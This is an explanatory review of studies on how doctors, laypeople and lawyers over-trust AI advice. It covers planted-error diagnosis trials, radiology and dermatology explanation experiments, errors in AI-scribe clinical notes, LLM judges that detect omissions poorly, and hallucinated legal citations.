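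Both trials were small, with 44 and 72 participants, and each covered only six cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, another planted-error study, gives some support to the first result. Radiology residents assessed breast images with risk estimates from ChatGPT. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments with correct estimates and 67.3% with deliberately wrong ones. Residents early in their training accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. This study also compared wrong advice with correct advice.

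Neither trial by Qazi and colleagues included a group that saw ChatGPT's diagnosis without its reasoning, so they can't show how much the explanation contributed. A recommendation alone may be enough to mislead doctors. Radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong mammogram categories that came with no explanation. Doctors in Qazi's trials also earned points for listing findings and next steps, which they could take from ChatGPT's text, so a higher score may partly reflect copying.

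Chanda and colleagues come closer to separating the two. Before revising an answer, each doctor judged whether the sources CORA cited supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether the doctor agreed with it.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to the correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
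| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors rarely gave up a correct answer when they found no support in the sources for CORA's answer, but usually did when they thought a source supported it. The evidence shown with an answer may therefore strongly affect whether doctors accept it. However, the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, and doctors who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources. The second row also covers only 48 decisions.

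It is also unclear whether doctors in these trials deferred to the advice because it came from an AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty followed recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI system or a human specialist. If that holds for wrong advice as well, a colleague's mistaken but well-argued opinion might have misled the doctors in Pakistan about as often. But one AI system, unlike a colleague, may advise thousands of doctors, who would then all receive the same mistake.

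## Doctors who could check the AI's explanation against an image

The trials with planted errors did not show whether ChatGPT's reasons helped or harmed the doctors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI output among radiologists, who could check it against the patient's scan. Diagnoses were clearly better with step-by-step explanations, so this trial is some of the strongest evidence that explanations can help professionals.

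### Twenty scans and three kinds of AI output

The 101 radiologists worked in the United States and had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases, taken from a series of teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. Radiologists typed their diagnosis in their own words and could take as long as they liked.

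The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in place and added none.

| GPT-4's output | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) |
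|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five | 209 words | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations also scored 7.2 points higher than those given a single diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those given a list. The list was slightly longer than the explanation, so length can't explain the advantage over the list. GPT-4 alone outscored all four groups, so even the best group would have done better on these cases by copying its answers.

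### Which diagnoses the radiologists accepted

Spitzer and colleagues also counted how often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis as their own. For the list, they counted only the first diagnosis. The false acceptance rate is how often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis as their own when it was wrong.

| GPT-4's output | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation | Correct diagnosis, sound explanation | Correct diagnosis, flawed explanation |
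|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25.0% | 30.6% | 90.1% | 81.2% |
| Ranked list of five | 63.3% | 80.0% | 87.7% | 75.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | no cases | 30.4% | 90.8% | 94.0% |

Radiologists who saw a list accepted 63% to 80% of wrong diagnoses, while those who saw step-by-step explanations accepted 30%. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise and correct the AI's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with a single diagnosis doesn't, because radiologists who saw one diagnosis with hardly any explanation accepted about as few wrong ones (25% to 31%). The step-by-step group differed from them mainly in accepting more correct diagnoses. This is still a better result than in the MIT Solve experiment or the tests of AI judges, where reasons made reviewers more willing to accept wrong answers as well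 as correct ones.

The last column gives another reason to doubt that radiologists were checking the reasoning. They accepted a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the steps leading to it were flawed (94.0%) than when the steps were sound (90.8%). If they had tested each step against the scan, they should have accepted the diagnosis less often when the steps were flawed. They may have tested the diagnosis itself instead. For example, if GPT-4 says that a liver mass is a cyst caused by a tapeworm, a radiologist knows that such cysts often contain smaller cysts and can look for them on the scan, whether or not the explanation mentions them.

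All the figures for wrong diagnoses come from a few cases. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases when it reasoned step by step and in five when it gave a single diagnosis, and its first choice on the list was wrong in seven. The 30.4% therefore comes from 92 decisions, with 23 radiologists each judging four cases. The mistakes were also not all in the same cases, and the wrong diagnoses on the lists may simply have been more believable.

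### Why a ranked list might mislead

Showing doctors a list of possible diagnoses led to the most over-trust, which is surprising because doctors are taught to write out several diagnoses to avoid settling on the first one that comes to mind. Spitzer and colleagues explain this with Fischhoff's work on fault trees, in which people who saw a shortened tree gave too little weight to the causes it left out. Radiologists who see five named diseases may likewise stop looking for a sixth.

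The fault-tree account could explain mistakes in the four cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list. In three other cases the right diagnosis was second, so a radiologist who never looked beyond the list could still have chosen it. The account doesn't explain why so many radiologists preferred the first item. They may have taken the order as a measure of probability, although GPT-4 didn't calculate any probabilities to produce it. The right diagnosis was never third, fourth or fifth in the 20 cases, so those entries made the list look thorough without making it more useful.

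The step-by-step format also connected one diagnosis to the findings in detail, whereas the list divided a similar number of words among five diagnoses. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of naming more diseases from the effect of saying less about each. Asking the radiologists would not have revealed the problem, since all three groups found GPT-4's help about equally useful.

### Better explanations or better diagnoses?

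The more often GPT-4's main diagnosis was right in a given format, the more the radiologists gained from that format. Asking a model to reason step by step can improve its answer as well as explain it. One more correct diagnosis in 20 could by itself raise a group's accuracy by up to five points, which would be most of the 7.2-point advantage over a single diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in each case. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with a single diagnosis, and 2.8 times as high as with a list. They then looked only at cases where GPT-4's output was equally right or equally wrong in every format. In these cases, radiologists were right 77.6% of the time without AI, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8%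 with a list and 94.0% with step-by-step explanations. The step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage.

The second test provides very little evidence about over-trust. The percentages match a set of only eight cases, and with scores this high GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them. The test therefore suggests that the format matters little when the advice is good. The evidence on whether step-by-step explanations help radiologists reject bad advice has to come from the remaining cases, in which the diagnosis and the explanation changed together. A cleaner experiment would keep the diagnosis fixed and change only the explanation.

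### Laypeople and family doctors looking at skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, kept the AI's answers comparable across formats and tested people with much less training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives main results that match those in the preprint.

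In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. They judged every photograph both with and without an AI system's prediction, which was right for ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group saw only the prediction and the system's confidence. The other three also saw either a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, photographs of similar cases with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, wrote the explanations after a separate system had made the predictions.

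The first three columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last is a calculation of what would happen with an AI that was right only half the time, if people responded to its right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment.

| Format | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change (AI right 10 times in 12) | Overall change if the AI were right half the time |
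|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points | −3.0 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | −3.1 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | −3.9 |

If *q* is the share of predictions that are right, then

overall change = *q* × gain when right − (1 − *q*) × loss when wrong

For written explanations and *q* = 10/12, this gives

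0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 = 7.6

which is the measured result apart from rounding. Written explanations came out best overall because the AI was usually right, not because they helped people tell when it was wrong. With a worse AI, the same explanations would have come out worst. (The overall differences between formats were not statistically significant, but the extra loss from written explanations, compared with the prediction alone, was.)

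The wrong explanations rarely contained anything made up. They typically listed real warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry or an irregular border, that were only partly present or hard to see in the photograph. In one case the system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma and gave as a reason that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Many harmless moles are slightly uneven. A dermatologist would weigh this against everything else in the photograph, but a layperson who looks for unevenness will find it and may take that as confirmation. These explanations resemble the loan memo with three true reasons, except that here the reader could see all the evidence.

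Xu and colleagues suggest that written explanations are persuasive because they take little effort to use. Readers have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs, whereas a paragraph gives them a finished argument. The text may also change what people see in the image by leading them to look for the features it mentions. The researchers did not test these ideas separately, and they acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident.

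Laypeople followed even the explanations that dermatologists rated as poor. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people with written explanations gained about 12 points more than those with heat maps and nine points more than those with similar photographs. These poor explanations still gave reasons for a particular diagnosis, unlike the empty paragraphs that failed to persuade Cai and colleagues' AI judges.

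### How resistant the doctors were

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of rashes and other skin conditions. This task was much harder, and their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong AI predictions changed their accuracy by about two points at most, whatever the format. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion.

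That may well be true, but the figures are weak evidence for it. Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points of accuracy. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would also count as unaffected, even though the AI had misled them. To measure over-trust in such a hard task, researchers need to count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, as Spitzer and colleagues did.

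To allow for the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave it to 320 medical students as well. They called participants *deferential* if they answered correctly only in cases where the AI was right. More students than doctors were deferential, and people who knew more about skin disease were less often so. But this measure partly reflects ability. A doctor who ignored the AI completely, and had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right, would fail two cases in which the AI was wrong with a probability of

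0.885 × 0.885 = 0.78

and so would usually look deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had done worse before they saw the AI's advice.

Written explanations improved the doctors' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. But doctors who saw written explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, with a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient to a specialist.

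The radiologists did best with written reasoning and the primary care doctors gained least from it, perhaps because both the explanations and the readers differed. In the skin study, GPT-4V explained another system's answer, whereas in the radiology trial GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis, which step-by-step reasoning may have improved. The radiologists were also specialists working with the kind of image they read every day. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists, also specialists, were right 79.9% of the time with an AI's prediction and 82.7% with the prediction and an explanation. The average gain was small, and 20 dermatologists did worse with the explanation.

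### Wrong categories on mammograms

Doctors can over-trust AI on medical images even when it offers no persuasive argument. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The interface had a heat map that readers could turn off, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows, but gave no written reasons. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the average experience of each group of radiologists.

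| Average experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 years | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 5.4 years | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 15.2 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have seen almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

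These drops are probably larger than in a real clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the system was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of systems in use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. There was also no comparison without advice, as in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, so the drops include the effect of losing a correct hint.

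*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids that problem, because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had wrongly marked harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms (dangerous bulges). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each figure is based on 30 readings, so it is far from certain that experts are completely immune, but this is more direct evidence that expertise protects against over-trust than the primary care doctors' results.

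In the skin study, laypeople's accuracy fell 14.6 points when they saw a wrong prediction alone and 21.1 points when it came with a written explanation. The drop without an explanation was more than two-thirds as large as the drop with one. This comparison covers only one task and one kind of reader, but it suggests that removing explanations from an AI system would leave much of the over-trust in place.

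### What the image and the reader's training contribute

The laypeople could see the same photograph as the AI, yet a written explanation misled them more than a bare prediction did. Seeing the photograph helped them little because they didn't know what an ordinary mole can look like. The radiologists could use the scan to challenge GPT-4's explanation. They could notice a finding that it had left out but that was still visible in the scan, or notice that a finding its diagnosis required was absent.

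Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it shows how an AI's failure to flag a cancer can lead readers to miss it too, even when the evidence is on the screen and they have the training to recognise it.

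One remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's advice. In the skin study, seeing the AI first did not change final accuracy, but it tended to increase the share of participants who were right only when the AI was right. The largest increase among doctors, 19 percentage points, came with written explanations. But if reviewers form their own view first, good advice may come too late. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. A hospital would have to weigh the errors this approach prevents against the correct suggestions that doctors then ignore.

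Sánchez hypothesizes that checking works better when an AI system points to a spot on an image, because the clinician can inspect it in moments, whereas checking a diagnosis argued in prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. A radiologist can also look over a whole scan for anything unexpected in far less time than a credit officer needs to read a file. A bank could make the officer's check easier by showing the latest correspondence with the company's largest customer next to the memo. Someone who understands lending would have to choose those documents, because an AI system that overlooked the cancellation letter when writing the memo might overlook it again when selecting documents.

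## Clinicians signing AI-drafted notes and messages

The radiologists who used GPT-4 could compare its explanation with the scan, but a doctor who signs an AI-drafted consultation note often has little more than memory of the conversation to check it against. Researchers have measured how often AI systems make errors in such notes and how well other AI systems detect them, but they have rarely measured which errors the signing clinician catches. The clearest evidence about clinicians comes from a related task, checking AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

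### How a conversation becomes a signed note

An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then uses an LLM to write a clinical note from the transcript. The clinician reads, edits and signs the draft, and the note joins the patient's record. *For the record*, a review of research on these systems, reports that a scribe takes about a minute to draft a note after a 15-minute consultation, and that clinicians in a simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Replaying the whole recording would take far longer, so clinicians who spend so little time on a draft have to check it mainly from memory. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *One note in three* that Great Britain does not class a scribe as a medical device if it summarises consultations for a clinician to review, and that this decision is based on the clinician's review.

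Nothing in a note points to an omission, just as nothing in the loan memo pointed to the missing cancellation letter. If the scribe leaves out a symptom, the note reads as though the patient never mentioned it. The clinician who saw the patient may still remember the symptom, but a colleague who reads the note a month later has no way to know about it.

*For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. Review can therefore work well, but speech recognition often produces wrong words, which a reader can see on the page.

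### Twenty doctors and four flawed replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edit them before "sending" them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the significant errors in four of the drafts. One misspelt a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. That advice was plausible because both conditions can cause vomiting and stomach pain.

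PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four flawed drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent the flawed drafts without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. Editing is therefore weak evidence that a doctor has checked a draft properly, yet hospitals and researchers often track how much clinicians edit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists the amount of editing among the common measures. It also reports that clinicians in live pilots used few AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, so the simulation may overstate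 how many flawed replies reach patients.

The doctors' opinions were again a poor guide to their performance, since 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. The study can't confirm this, because it did not vary the share of flawed drafts. It also gave every doctor AI drafts, so it doesn't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

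In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% said they correct nearly all of the documentation, while 16% said they correct a tenth or less. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. These answers cover only the errors the GPs noticed.

### What three scribes got wrong

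Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, to count all errors, including those a clinician might miss. The consultations included recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, simulated American appointments, and scenarios that the researchers wrote. The scribes produced 565 notes.

An AI model searched each note 12 times, usually for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. After it discarded the less important ones, two models from different companies compared the remaining 5,898 with the transcripts. They were told to reject any criticism they could reasonably dispute, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 of the notes (31.3%). Some findings described the same error because the searches overlapped, and the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct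 errors. A doctor on the research team judged 20 of 21 sampled findings genuine, and an independent clinician judged all 12 in another sample genuine.

The six largest groups of findings were:

| Kind of error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines missing or wrong | 111 | The note gives half the paracetamol dose that the doctor specified |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | The name is inaudible, and the note calls the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
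| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | The doctor mentions gastroenteritis, but the note contains only the advice |
| Vague times turned into dates | 44 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific calendar date |
| Patient's account written up as an examination | 42 | The note of a telephone call includes examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | The note records a heart tracing that reception has yet to book |

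Most of these errors are in text that the clinician could read and question. The exceptions are the missing diagnoses, all from one scribe, and some of the errors about allergies and medicines. In one case, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded only a prescription and left out the allergy status.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many clinics would supply names and sometimes dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The strictness of the review changes the share much more. Fox and colleagues rechecked the candidate errors in 115 of the notes, asking one of the models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of these notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The "one note in three" figure therefore counts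 errors that are hard to dispute, and many clinicians would find more. The two clinicians who checked the findings also saw 13 candidate errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real.

This strictness also affects the apparent frequency of omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in three earlier audits by human reviewers. The checking models upheld 24.6% of the possible fabrications but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. Fabrications could be checked against the transcript, whereas confirming an omission required judging whether the missing fact belonged in the note. The studies' results are closer when they are compared by the share of notes affected instead of the share of errors. The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and doctors in a study by Taylor and colleagues found them in 18% of their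 own AI-drafted notes.

The census did not measure how many of these errors a signing clinician would have caught, or whether clinicians' own notes are better. Clinicians also leave things out. When the same team used an AI model to compare 98 clinician-written notes from the two public collections with their transcripts, every note had at least one significant discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. The notes in the first collection were deliberately brief, and the comparison used a different standard from the census, so the figures can't show which kind of note is more reliable.

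### Why AI judges miss what is absent

Clinics could ask a second AI model to compare each note with its transcript before the clinician signs it. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested how well such AI judges work. Scoring the judges required notes with known errors.

The researchers first had a model list the facts in each transcript and other models check the list. They then corrected a clinician's note until it contained the important facts, and made copies of the corrected note, each with one fact removed, added or altered. The main test used 293 copies with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact, each paired with its corrected original.

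Removing a fact from a clinical note was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed a check by other models, usually because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. The final set therefore includes 143 omissions in which part of the fact, or a second mention of it, remains elsewhere in the note.

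The researchers tested eight versions of an AI judge, which scored the flawed and clean notes separately. They then calculated

paired score = share of pairs with the flawed note scored lower + ½ × share of ties

A judge that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. On omissions, the best version scored the flawed note lower in 43% of pairs and the same in 41%, which gives

0.43 + ½ × 0.41 = 0.635

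or 0.634 before rounding. On added or altered facts, the eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94. On omissions they scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

A clinic would have only one note and no clean copy to compare it with. The last two columns of the table below show how well the judges flagged single notes with omissions. All three versions in the table combined eight answers from the model.

| What the judge did | Paired score, added or altered facts | Paired score, omissions | Catch rate, omissions | False alarm rate |
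|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy, answered yes or no | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Checked accuracy and completeness, answered yes or no | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Checked accuracy and completeness, gave a score out of ten | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

When asked to look for missing information, the judge caught many more omissions. But it also flagged more of the clean notes, almost a third of them, so its flags gave clinicians very little information.

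Fox and colleagues argue that an open question such as "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check. A model can look for an invented dose in the transcript, but to catch a missing allergy it first has to work out that the note should mention one. They cite earlier research by Fu and colleagues, who found that models detect insertions in a document much better than deletions, even when the original is available. Language models relate pieces of text to one another, and a deletion leaves no piece to relate. Fu and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by inserting markers where they had deleted text, but a reviewer can't do this without already knowing where the gap is.

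These failures differ from those of the AI judges that a plausible explanation swayed, since nobody was arguing for the notes here. The results depend on the model and its settings. The eight versions used a GPT model with reasoning turned off. Turning it on raised one judge's paired score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 in a subset of the pairs. A Gemini model caught about 20% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of about 2%, but its paired score was also far higher on added or altered facts (0.96) than on omissions (0.68).

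### Listing the facts first

The researchers caught some of the omissions by replacing the open question with a series of narrow ones. First, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate items and grades how much each remaining fact matters. The model then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, at a false alarm rate of 2.7%, and 39.7% of the omissions of critical facts.

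When the researchers gave an ordinary judge a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. When they asked for a separate answer on each fact, it rose to 0.786. The list alone therefore accounts for about 30% of the improvement, and answering item by item accounts for the rest.

Averaging the answers would lose much of this benefit. A note that contains 37 of 38 facts is 97% complete, but the missing fact may be a penicillin allergy. The clean notes averaged only 95.3% on this measure because the lists included facts that a good note can leave out. In the same subset of pairs, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% at the same false alarm rate.

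A cheaper version gives one model the whole procedure in a single prompt and lets it reason. It caught 36.9% of notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of 6.2%, for about 5 cents a note instead of 45. But it returns only a score, so the clinician still has to find the missing fact, which the step-by-step version names.

The table below applies both sets of rates to 1,000 hypothetical notes, of which 154 have an omission, as in the census.

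| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes flagged | 61 | 109 |
| Flagged notes with an omission | 38 | 57 |
| Unflagged notes with an omission | 116 | 97 |
| Share of unflagged notes with an omission | 12.4% | 10.9% |

Overall, 15.4% of notes have an omission. Among notes that the step-by-step tool doesn't flag, 12.4% still do, so the lack of a flag is only slightly reassuring. If clinicians read unflagged notes less carefully, they could miss more omissions than they would without the tool, much as the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment did when the prescribing system raised no alert about a harmful drug.

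Real notes were also harder to judge than the constructed ones. Among 261 notes from the census, the step-by-step version flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which the census had found no error. Some flags in the second group may have been right, since the census was so strict. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. After the researchers reset its cut-off for these notes, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%.

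Both versions did badly when the note still contained a second full mention of the missing fact elsewhere. The step-by-step version caught none of these 57 cases, and the single prompt caught four. The step-by-step version was also weaker on added or altered facts, with a paired score of 0.661, because an invented fact does not remove any listed fact from the note. A clinic that used it would need another check for invented facts.

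Fox and colleagues designed the step-by-step version themselves and work at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools. The version also resembles the way they built the test, which could give it an unfair advantage. However, a separate, simpler system that also listed facts did about as well on the paired score, which counts against this objection. In ten cases where the step-by-step version and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a doctor who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the step-by-step version every time. But the doctor was a co-author, and no independent clinician has confirmed that the omissions in the test matter in practice.

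### How well people notice omissions

The judges' results do not show that people also find omissions harder to catch than inventions, and very few studies have tested this. In the closest comparison, by Biro and colleagues, doctors caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each, according to Fox and colleagues. The study used only four flawed drafts, so it could easily have missed a difference between the two. The doctors also had the patient's message, which is much shorter than a consultation and easier to compare with a draft.

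Fox and colleagues collected the other published figures they could find. In one study, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions. In another, 12 radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in radiology reports. This task was easier because a missing word can make a sentence read oddly. Two doctors judging whether clinical texts contained a wrong statement were correct 81% and 69% of the time. None of these studies compared omissions with inventions in the same documents, so the differences between the figures may come from the tasks.

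Any such comparison also needs agreement on what counts as an omission. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that suggests facts missing from AI-written hospital summaries. Two clinicians independently reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.8. A study's catch rate could therefore be quite different depending on which clinician's judgement it used as the answer key.

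### Checking one note in two ways

Suppose a patient phones a GP after five days of fever and a cough that brings up phlegm. The patient has no chest pain or breathlessness, and mentions once having had hives after taking penicillin. The GP suspects a chest infection and prescribes doxycycline for five days, avoiding penicillin because of the allergy. The patient should call again in a week if no better, and go to hospital if breathing becomes difficult. The scribe drafts this note:

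> Five-day history of productive cough and fever. No chest pain or breathlessness. Chest clear on examination. Likely chest infection. Doxycycline for five days. Review in one week if no better.

If the GP starts with the draft, they compare each sentence with the call. They delete "Chest clear on examination" because nobody can listen to a chest over the telephone. The rest is true, and the GP may now feel that the check has worked and sign the note, although it omits both the allergy and the warning about breathing. The choice of doxycycline doesn't reveal the missing allergy, because a doctor might also prescribe it to someone without one.

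Suppose instead that the GP writes a short list before opening the draft, and then looks for each item.

| GP's list | In the draft? |
|---|---|
| Likely chest infection | Yes |
| No chest pain or breathlessness | Yes |
| Penicillin allergy: hives | No |
| Doxycycline for five days | Yes |
| Call again in a week if no better | Yes |
| Go to hospital if breathing becomes difficult | No |

Checking that each item on the list appears in the note catches both omissions, but it misses the invented examination, because the GP would not list something that never happened. A full check therefore also requires comparing each item in the note with the consultation to find inventions.

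Writing the list first matters because the draft may influence what the GP thinks of, as the shortened fault tree did even for experienced mechanics. The list still depends on the GP's memory, so an allergy the GP has forgotten will be missing from both documents. Fixed headings for allergies, medicines, diagnosis and warnings would help, and the first three cover the most common omissions in the census.

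The GP should also check that each item is where the next reader will look for it. If the draft mentioned the penicillin allergy only to explain the choice of doxycycline and left the allergy section blank, the GP could reasonably tick the item off. Another doctor who looked only at the allergy section might then prescribe penicillin.

None of these studies tested such lists with clinicians, so the evidence for them comes from the results with AI judges and the older research about missing causes. Writing the lists would also take some of the time that scribes are meant to save. Six items might take a minute, but Fox and colleagues listed an average of 24 facts that each note should contain when they wrote their own consultations, and a clinician who listed that many would already have written much of the note.

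## Invented citations and real citations that do not support the claim

A citation names the document to check, unlike a clinical note that omits an allergy, which gives its reader nothing to look up. Lawyers and scientists cite sources for much of what they assert, so they should be well placed to catch an AI system's errors. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* quotes a 2026 letter to *The Lancet* in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues observe that a reference implies both that a source exists and that it supports the claim. As with the loan memo, a lookup can expose an invented source, but finding out that a real source doesn't support the claim requires reading it.

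### What counts as a hallucination

Many legal research tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which an LLM writes an answer from documents the system finds in a legal database. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside two tools from LexisNexis's main competitor, Thomson Reuters. They argue that the promise holds only in the sense that the links lead to real documents, a standard that a tool could meet by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

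Their definition covers both errors. An answer is *hallucinated* if it contains a false statement, or if it is correct but *misgrounded*, meaning that it cites a source that does not support it. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. In 2024, "yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, was accurate. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, was misgrounded. "Yes" with no citation was *incomplete* but not hallucinated, as was a refusal to answer.

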